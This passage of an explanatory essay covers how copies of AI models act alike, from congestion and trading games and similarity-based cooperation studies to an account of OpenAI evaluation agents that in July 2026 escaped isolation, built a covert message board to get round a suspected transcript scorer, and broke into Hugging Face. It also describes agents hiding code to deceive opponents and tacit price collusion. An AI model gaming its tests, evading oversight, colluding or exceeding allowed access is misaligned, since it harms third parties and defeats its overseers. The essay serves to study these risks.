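Giving agents different information can supply some of this variety. When 5 agents out of 20 received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing also helped, cutting the average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Copies of the newer GPT-6 Luna, with default reasoning, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also responded to the warning by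 avoiding the recommended road, but this lengthened their trips by only three to five minutes.

People who share a road with such agents can benefit from their mistake. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Ezaki and colleagues may have strengthened the effect by prompting every agent to consider how others would react, and they did not test groups that combined different models.

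*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a related failure with three or four agents and a resource that could serve only one or two at a time. Demand exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Random choices at the right rate would have produced overload in about 26% to 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson emphasise that agents with similar reasoning tend to ask at the same time. But the larger models must also have asked too often, because overload could have occurred in at most two-thirds of rounds if average demand had been no higher than capacity. The comparison between larger and smaller models also mixed runs with different settings.

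A more detailed traffic simulation had better results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Agent-Based Urban Mobility Simulations* (2026), drivers helped by a language model spread out more evenly than drivers following fixed rules. With 500 drivers, the share who reached their destination rose from 70% to about 90% in the best case, although the share of time spent stuck also rose in some versions. Drivers in a city have different positions and destinations, which probably leads copies of a model to make more varied choices than they do between two identical roads.

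### Evidence from markets

The same effect could appear outside a laboratory in trading, since traders who all buy at once push up the price they pay. In a simulation of cryptocurrency trading in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025), agents using the same model often made identical decisions, which could amplify price movements. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang as evidence that access to generative AI has produced monoculture in real cryptocurrency trading.

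*AIDA* (2026) used AI service outages to study how much real traders depend on those services. On Base, a network connected to the Ethereum blockchain, operators launched about 24% fewer trading programs in hours when OpenAI's services were down, although the true drop could be anywhere from 1% to 41%. Programs already running kept trading as usual. Many operators evidently rely on the same few companies to write their code, but this doesn't show that the finished programs make the same trades. They could have different strategies even if one model wrote them all, and a program that no longer calls the model can't be affected by the model's later outputs.

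## Cooperation between agents that know they are similar

In the matching and avoiding games, both players gained from the same outcomes. Copies of a model can also meet in situations where each could gain at the other's expense, for example when they negotiate for two different companies. If they know they are similar, they may still have a reason to cooperate, though philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is a good one.

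The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

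### What changes when the partner is a copy

Suppose the partner is an exact copy of the player, with the same instructions and information, and always makes the same choice. Then one can no longer get 5 points while the other gets 0. Both get 3 if the player cooperates and 1 if the player defects.

Supporters of evidential decision theory think this is a good reason to cooperate, because they treat a choice as evidence about what the copy will do. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *m*, they expect 3*m* points from cooperating and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m* from defecting. Cooperating is better when *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

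Supporters of causal decision theory judge a choice only by what it causes. The copy decides separately, so the player can't affect the probability *q* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating earns 3*q* points on average and defecting earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is higher for every value of *q*.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. A person can take only a closed box, or take both the box and $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if she predicted that the person would leave the $1,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. The partner's cooperation corresponds to the $1 million, and the extra gain from defecting corresponds to the $1,000. The similarity between the players makes each a good predictor of the other. Lewis considers defecting rational.

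The main argument for cooperating, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?", is that people who cooperate with their copies foreseeably end up with more. Leslie (1991) adds that a person with an exact double can guarantee what the double does by doing it himself. He calls this "quasi-causing" and grants that it isn't true causation, but thinks it works just as well for getting things done. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that causal theorists have to accept that rational people sometimes choose an act over a more desirable one.

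Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends causal decision theory against this argument by distinguishing people who do well because of their decisions from people who do well because of their opportunities. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone whose copy cooperates can choose between 3 points and 5, while someone whose copy defects can choose between 0 and 1. The cooperator ends up richer, but had better options and chose the worse of the two. Wells also describes a new problem in which, he argues, a "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against evidential decision theory.

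The causal reply is persuasive for an agent whose copy has already decided, but much less relevant to a developer choosing how a model should behave before running two copies of it. The developer's choice causes what both copies do, so a causal theorist could also recommend building agents that cooperate with their copies.

### Programs that recognise their own code

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) moves the decision to this earlier point. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then makes the choice. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

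A program can be written to cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and to defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Submitting a different program causes the other program to defect, so the players don't need evidential reasoning.

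The idea is older than the name. A later article, also titled *Program equilibrium*, describes a BASIC program that Howard published in 1988. The program printed "Same Program" when given its own code and "Different Program" when given anything else.

Cooperation is fragile when it requires identical code, because two programs that follow the same rule but use different variable names would defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually does whatever the opponent's program would do against it. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the cooperation of the one it simulates. Against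 a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95% of the time.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends this approach to many more outcomes. It also proves that programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome available in Tennenholtz's setting unless they have access to the same random numbers.

Neither method suits large AI models well. Companies rarely reveal their models' weights to competitors, and a model reading another of the same size would need an input as large as itself.

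### When a noisy measure is enough

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each agent sees a single number measuring how different the two agents are, instead of the other's full code. In the paper's example, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Each player chooses a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the agents always cooperate and get 3 points each.

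Suppose one player lowers a threshold to 0.8 in order to defect more often. The gap is now 0.2, so that player's agent defects 40% of the time. But the other agent also receives a higher reported difference and defects 20% of the time. With these payoffs, defecting always adds 1 point to an agent's own score, and a partner's cooperation adds 3. The player who lowered the threshold therefore gets

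0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8 points,

which is less than 3. If a partner's cooperation added only 1.5 points, the change would pay, because 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.6. With this kind of noise, cooperation holds when it is worth at least twice as much to the partner as defecting is to oneself.

The information also has to be credible and concern how the agents make the decision in question. Even then, both agents always defecting is another equilibrium, so the measure makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it.

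Oesterheld and colleagues also trained neural networks, which were not language models, on a more complicated version of the game. When two networks simply learned to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random networks, and partial cooperation then persisted in 26 of them. On average, the networks got a little over half of the possible gain from cooperating.

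In a symmetric game where the payoffs add up in this simple way, and with a similarity measure that meets several conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same score. The proof relies partly on the fact that the player with the lower score can gain by submitting a copy of the other's agent. This is good for fairness, but rewarding similarity also encourages people to use the same agent, which promotes monoculture.

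### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models respond to a score for how similar another agent is to them. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and that the other agent had the same information. They also told each model to maximise its own points. The researchers made up the similarity scores and collected ten answers for each decision.

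| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none at 0% to full at 100%, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Up to 70% at a score of 80%, then back to none |
| GPT-4o | Random choices at every score, with slightly more cooperation at higher ones |

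Six models went from no cooperation to full cooperation, which they reached at scores between 60% and 80%. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated out of self-interest. The researchers used another model to classify this reasoning. That model often found arguments about getting more points but rarely concern for the total score. At high similarity, it classified up to 96% of the reasoning as arguing that similar players would reach the same decision.

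GPT-5.4 mini used the same fact to reach the opposite conclusion. At a score of 100%, it reasoned that defecting was better whatever the partner did, and that the partner would reason the same way, so both would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar argument at 100%. But in one answer at 80%, it compared 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points for cooperating with 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, and chose to cooperate.

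That calculation assumes that the partner does the opposite in the other 20% of cases, which makes cooperation worthwhile only above 75% similarity. Most models that did a calculation assumed instead that a partner who did not copy them would defect. Defecting then always earns 1 point, while cooperating at 60% similarity earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so cooperation is worthwhile above 50%. A model can therefore justify either choice at "60% similar", depending on what it assumes about the other 40%.

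All nine models were fairly small, cheap or old, so the strongest current models may behave differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, this kind of cooperation could become more common.

### How much similarity is required

Kundu and colleagues also propose a formal account of this reasoning. Suppose both players use a strategy *s*, and one considers switching to another strategy, *s′*. Let *b* be the probability, from that player's point of view, that the partner would make the same switch. Otherwise, the partner keeps using *s*. The pair is in a *b*-similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise the player's expected score *u*:

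*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *bs′* + (1 − *b*)*s*) for every *s′*.

When *b* = 0, the partner never follows, and the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When *b* = 1, the partner always follows, so the players use the strategy that works best when both use it.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting for certain. The partner also defects with probability *b*, so the expected score is

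*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*.

This is no better than 3 if *b* is at least 1/2. The threshold is lower than the 71% calculated earlier because here a player who keeps cooperating can count on the partner to do the same.

The definition also allows mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the player considers defecting with a small probability ε. The partner would then defect with probability *b*ε, and the two would make their random choices independently. The four possible outcomes give an expected score of

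3(1 − ε)(1 − *b*ε) + 0 × (1 − ε)*b*ε + 5ε(1 − *b*ε) + 1 × ε × *b*ε = 3 + (2 − 3*b*)ε − *b*ε².

When ε is very small, the last term hardly matters, because a player who defects rarely will seldom do so at the same time as the partner. Defecting alone gains the player 2 points and being the only one to cooperate loses 3, but the partner defects only *b* times as often as the player. The switch therefore benefits the player if 2 − 3*b* is positive, so mutual cooperation is stable only if *b* is at least 2/3.

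At *b* = 0.6, for example, defecting for certain would reduce the player's score from 3 to 2.6, but defecting one time in six would raise it slightly, to about 3.02. Mutual cooperation therefore passes the test only if mixed strategies are excluded.

The paper's general formula for two-player games with two actions gives the same result. It contains a squared term whose size depends on

κ = 3 − 0 − 5 + 1 = −1.

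With the experiment's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, κ is 2 − 0 − 3 + 1 = 0, so the squared term disappears and both tests give a threshold of 1/2. The difference between the tests matters only when κ is not zero. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula also predicts partial cooperation at lower similarity. When *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which is 2/3 when *b* = 1/2.

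This account describes how an agent might reason but doesn't settle whether it should reason that way. A causal decision theorist who saw the similarity as only a correlation would still defect at every value of *b*.

### Where the models depart from the theory

Some results fit the theory well. When Kundu and colleagues made mutual cooperation worth 5 or 10 points instead of 2, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20% or 10% respectively. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10% to 30%. In the original game, Gemini also switched more sharply, and close to the predicted 50%, when it reasoned at greater length.

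The wording of the score affected the models' choices more than it should have. "20% different" means the same as "80% similar", but when the score was given as a difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

Cooperation was also much weaker with three players. Each could contribute one point to a common fund, which grew by half and was then split equally among all three. Contributors got back only half a point of their own contribution, so they gained only if contributing made others likely to contribute too. Gemini usually contributed at scores of 60% or more, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

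Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner has a 50% chance of following, both will follow only 25% of the time. But their theory gives a threshold of 50% in this game too. A player who contributes gets back half a point from their own contribution and, on average, another half from the partners who follow. The player doesn't need both partners to follow, so the models seem to have been more cautious than the theory justifies.

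The most worrying result is that some models cooperated in response to meaningless similarity scores. In another test, the prompt named a benchmark as the supposed source of the score, such as a set of moral dilemmas or a personality test. Two of the ten benchmarks were coin tosses and dice rolls by an outside process, and this was clear from the prompt. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores on these too. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that someone had calculated a similarity score but that it wasn't available.

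Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four benchmarks. On expert-level exam questions, where the models' answers often differed, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. When the models judged their similarity themselves after reading a partner's answers and explanations, they gave much higher similarity scores and averaged 1.62 points. They earned the extra points because they overestimated their similarity. This helps when both models do it, but a model that did it alone would be exposed to defection by its partner.

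### Similarity judged from code

Agents could compare programs directly instead of relying on a reported score. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program to play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could read each other's code during the game. The agents were prompted to write programs that judged similarity by methods such as searching for keywords, rather than requiring identical code.

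Across ten pairs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The agents had written their programs separately, so unlike with Tennenholtz's program, cooperation didn't depend on identical files.

This is weak evidence that similarity caused the cooperation. The game was repeated, so a program could punish a defection in the next round, which is a well-known way to sustain cooperation between quite different players. The prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's previous move) as a fallback. Two programs that followed only those suggestions would have cooperated in every round. A fairer test would use a single round, or compare these programs with others that could not read the opponent's code.

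### Forged similarity

The more agents reward similarity, the more an agent can gain by faking it. In the single-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that convinces its partner that they are copies of each other and then defects gets 5 points, and the partner gets 0.

Comparing complete files gives good protection, as long as each player runs the file it submitted. Looser checks are easier to fool. For example, one method suggested to the DeepSeek agents was to count how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the other program, but a programmer could add these words any number of times without changing what the program does.

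Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner recorded an attempt of this kind in a different game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. They told an agent built on Kimi-K2 that it could deceive its opponent. The agent planned to copy parts of the opponent's program so that its own would look "harmless and familiar", while hiding a calculation that predicted the opponent's next move. The finished program contained both the copied parts and the hidden calculation. The disguise probably made no difference, because the agent had already noted that the opponent's program didn't examine its decision-making. Overall, agents allowed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents.

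A single score is even easier to forge than code, because the number doesn't show how it was obtained. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate deployed agents with invented scores, and advise against using unverifiable ones. An independent organisation could run the tests and sign the results, but a signature would show only who issued a score, not whether it measured anything relevant. Some of the models cooperated even when the score measured nothing relevant.

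### The same model with different instructions

Even an honestly reported similarity score can mislead if it compares the underlying models and not the agents as deployed. Two companies might negotiate using the same model, but one might instruct its agent to get the best deal by any means. A test of the underlying model would find no difference between the agents. If the other company's agent cooperated because of that result and the instructed agent defected, the cooperating agent would get nothing.

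For this reason, Kundu and colleagues count two agents as exact copies only if they have the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. In practice, operators write different instructions for different jobs. Even small changes in instructions can have a large effect. When Ballestero and colleagues told only one of two copies to pick randomly from a list, the copies almost stopped agreeing.

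Some evidence suggests that models can consider how a partner will reason. Za, Panos and Cuheln, cited by Kundu and colleagues, found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reach the same conclusion, rather than on whether the two were the same model. The prompt in the nine-model experiment also described similarity in reasoning and did not mention a common base. But it is hard to find out how a partner will reason. The best test would include the partner's current instructions and a decision close to the real one, but an operator could still change the instructions afterwards.

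### Cooperation at customers' expense

Cooperation is good for the players, but it may be bad for everyone else. In one of the games that Kundu and colleagues used, two shops sell the same product, and each chooses a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, each shop earns that amount. If they differ, both sell at the lower price, but the cheaper shop earns $2 more than that price and the other earns $2 less. Ordinary competition leads both shops to charge $2, and the paper counts both charging $5 as full cooperation.

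Suppose both shops charge $5 and one considers cutting its price to $4. If the other doesn't follow, the first shop earns $6, and if the other does, it earns $4. Its expected earnings are therefore

(1 − *b*) × 6 + *b* × 4 = 6 − 2*b*,

which is no better than $5 once *b* reaches 1/2. Above 2/3, charging $5 is the only equilibrium. The competitive price of $2 stops being stable above 2/5, because a shop that raises its price to $5 has a good enough chance that the other will follow.

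In the experiment, Gemini cooperated at high similarity in this game much as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek did too, except that it mostly defected at 100% similarity. Gemma cooperated only at 100%, and then about 60% of the time. The prompts printed in the paper mention actions and points but not shops or customers, so the results don't show that these models would knowingly overcharge people. But a model may not recognise collusion when the prompt describes it only as a way to earn points.

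This kind of collusion would be hard to detect because the shops wouldn't need to exchange messages or make an agreement. Each agent would only have to know that the other was similar and expect it to reason the same way. Agents can also cooperate against their operators' wishes by communicating, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but then investigators have messages to read.

Kundu and colleagues recommend safeguards against collusion but do not work out what these should be. One possibility is to keep competing sellers' agents from learning which models the others use, as A2A already allows, but this also makes it harder for customers to guard against shared errors. Disclosing each agent's model to a regulator or auditor, but not to competing agents, would avoid some of this conflict. It would work less well if the agents could recognise each other from their behaviour. In a 2026 paper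 that Kundu and colleagues discuss, Meulemans and colleagues study models that infer their similarity from past interactions.

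## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

Most of the cooperation described so far took place in games set up by researchers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and worked together for days without being asked. Their work grew into a real attack on Hugging Face, the company that maintains Transformers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

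Most of what is known comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, from the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from their messages, actions and written reasoning.

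### Impossible tasks and a shared server

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string that proves it broke in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a closed workspace that was supposed to have no internet access. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure what the models could do without them.

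Some of the tasks can't be done, because the flaw doesn't give access to the string. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Agents that got stuck began to look around, and one of the few things they could reach was the server that supplied software packages to all the agents. There they could see traces of each other's downloads and create folders with names they chose. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used a folder name to ask for ideas, and others replied in the same way.

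The table combines the dates in the two reports.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In a training run, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents find such notes and add their own |
| 26–27 June | ExploitGym agents gain administrator access to the server. An alert leads staff to their message board, but the staff let the test continue |
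| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new board and, some hours later, a second one that becomes the main one |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posts them on the board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join them |
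| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI links it to its own agents on 20 July and says so publicly the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the chances to stop the agents earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board when the tests resumed.

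### Two models with unequal parts

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and says it was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The research model carried out the main series of break-ins.

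Sol accounted for a higher share of the agents that used the message board, about 10% (122 of 1,196 transcripts). Sol may have had a weaker tendency to join the attack, or its agents may have had other tasks, smaller budgets or different starting times. Neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched for each model, so nobody outside the company can calculate how likely each model's agents were to take part.

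### How the agents divided the work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that a second check would examine their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They therefore started several large projects to get round this check. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly a search for information about how the scoring worked.

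OpenAI wasn't running the second check. As Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have submitted their strings and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on the same false assumption, which the message board helped to spread. The agent that had started the main board included the warning about the strict scorer in the notes it handed to its successor.

The successor had the same task and a much larger budget. It wrote in its reasoning that it should delegate rather than own everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment traceable to this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned newcomers to separate "lanes".

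The agents also developed words for managing shared files and tools, such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". In one team, only one agent, the owner, was allowed to change a certain file. When the file vanished and the owner didn't respond, a teammate tested its own copy, looked up how the team had dealt with an earlier absence, and announced a countdown so that others could object. It then restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

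Other attempts were much less successful. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody did. Another put a hold on some shared code, then found that someone had overwritten it. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

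### Sharing results and drawing in newcomers

Most messages passed on knowledge rather than orders. The investigators sorted them by simple text patterns and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, about 19,000 questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 in the category for holds, assignments and plans. Agents also sent programs and notes as files, which they had to split into hundreds or thousands of pieces because a folder name holds so little. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and could rebuild 4,489 of them.

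The board let agents learn from experiments that a lone agent couldn't have used. In one case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own workspace, announced what it was about to do, and never posted again. Within minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test. In other experiments, the useful information appeared only after the agent running the experiment had submitted its answer and shut down, so only the others could use it.

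Some agents recruited volunteers for such experiments, looking for those with little budget left, and they could be insistent. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off by two hours, another told it to honour the commitment, because it had already spoiled its own chance of passing and the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone ahead.

Most agents joined the board without being recruited. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 22% that no model had ever solved, and that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Once on the board, agents quickly took up whatever the others were doing. Of 533 agents active there when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

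Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment or taking a share of the work, and 21 as wanting to help the group (an agent could have several reasons). The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. At least one refused to join, but the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

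### What the shared model contributed

The agents all ran on the same model, or on one of two, but they also had the same kind of task, the same environment and incentives, and a place where they could all write. Any of these might explain part of what happened.

The agents clearly needed a common space, but it didn't have to be one particular place. OpenAI's rebuild wiped the old board and blocked some of the routes they had used, but the agents had a new board within a day or so of the restart. They also exchanged some files through outside services. Their shared surroundings explain why they met where they did. An agent without internet access had few places to look for help, and the package server was one of them.

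Having exactly the same task mattered less. Agents with identical tasks did form teams, but the largest projects brought together agents with many different tasks. These agents shared an incentive, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent could pass without making another less likely to pass. Helping therefore required much less sacrifice than it does in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even the agents that risked their own tasks often reasoned that they had little left to lose.

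Some evidence suggests that the shared model also helped. The messages were so compressed that an outsider would struggle to follow them, but other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar tasks. Several agents also seem to have had the same ideas independently. Two created personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently did not copy the first. One would expect this from copies of a model, but both agents were also dealing with the same problem, a list of messages that had grown too long.

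The model's training is probably the better explanation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. Its review of past training runs found that agents had occasionally improvised other channels and that training had reinforced this. The research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed. Every copy may therefore have started the test with the same habit of looking for other agents and working with them. If so, the shared model mattered because it gave thousands of agents this habit at once, and none of them needed to know that the others were copies.

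The agents' published remarks don't suggest that they cooperated because they were alike, as some models did in the similarity experiments. They did call each other "exact duplicates", but this meant that they had the same task. They also wrote about "peers" and "the collective", but didn't give a shared model as a reason to trust or help anyone. However, the investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, and reasoning about being copies was not one of them, so the unpublished material could contain many such remarks.

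Coordination did not require identical models, since Sol agents joined the same board and used what they found there. One repeated a break-in method that another agent had developed, and another used a credential from the board to read protected data. On 19 July, agents running on a third internal model used material that earlier agents had left on the package server. But all three models came from OpenAI, and the reports don't say whether they shared a base model. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which would suggest that the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

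Nobody has run the same test with a mixed population, so it is unknown how much the shared model contributed. A good comparison would keep the tasks, server and budgets the same and vary only which models took part. It would also include copies of a model never trained to collaborate, to separate the effect of being copies from the effect of that training. The investigators could not make these comparisons because OpenAI had locked away the research model.

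### Communication without an agreed protocol

The agents had no agreed protocol, such as A2A, for contacting one another. They began with a few English words in a folder name and added rules as they ran into problems. They started their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in the usual tool, which listed folders in reverse alphabetical order. They added the names of the sender and recipient, then mailboxes, and finally cryptographic signatures, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures and had signed 429 messages between them. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

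An operator therefore can't keep agents apart just by withholding a protocol. If they can write somewhere that other agents can read, a common language may be enough for them to develop their own. Formal standards are still useful, since the agents lost time to confused identities, overwritten files and a message list too long to read. Besides a common language, the agents shared OpenAI's training in collaboration. Agents without that training might take much longer to organise themselves, or might not try.

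### Limits of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their first two drafts relied on about 285 selected transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check this fuller set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and could trace 99 to an agent in the set. They estimate that the set covers slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

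The investigators did not have time to read all the transcripts, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They warn that it made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have misled them without their noticing. Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. If it tends to treat a certain kind of behaviour as acceptable, it could have both engaged in that behaviour and failed to report it. The transcripts are not entirely reliable either, because about 7% contain records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

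The investigation was also limited by its terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only a short period, 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation that seems most important for the shared model rests on OpenAI's account alone.

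OpenAI could also remove confidential details, and it allowed only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their original wording. The investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their findings.

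The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. The outside investigators think that most agents wanted to learn about the scorer. Their classifier labelled this as the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents it examined, and the search for solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30%. The investigators concede that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

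### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from the agents' environment and stopped all use of the research model. It is also restricting network access and putting risky agents in more strongly isolated workspaces. In training, it plans to discourage cheating more consistently and to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified sources. Staff will now also have to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents.

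The company has also extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but neither report describes an outside test of this claim. An alert is also of little use unless staff act on it, and in June they traced suspicious activity to the message board but let the test continue. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the agents if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

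## Whether models from different makers fail independently

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, all running on that company's models, worked for days under the same false assumption about how their test was scored. Using models from several companies could guard against such shared mistakes, but how much it helps depends on whether models from different makers make different mistakes. As with the two systems that checked invoices for fraud, a second model adds little if it misses the same cases as the first.

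### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to a common set of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

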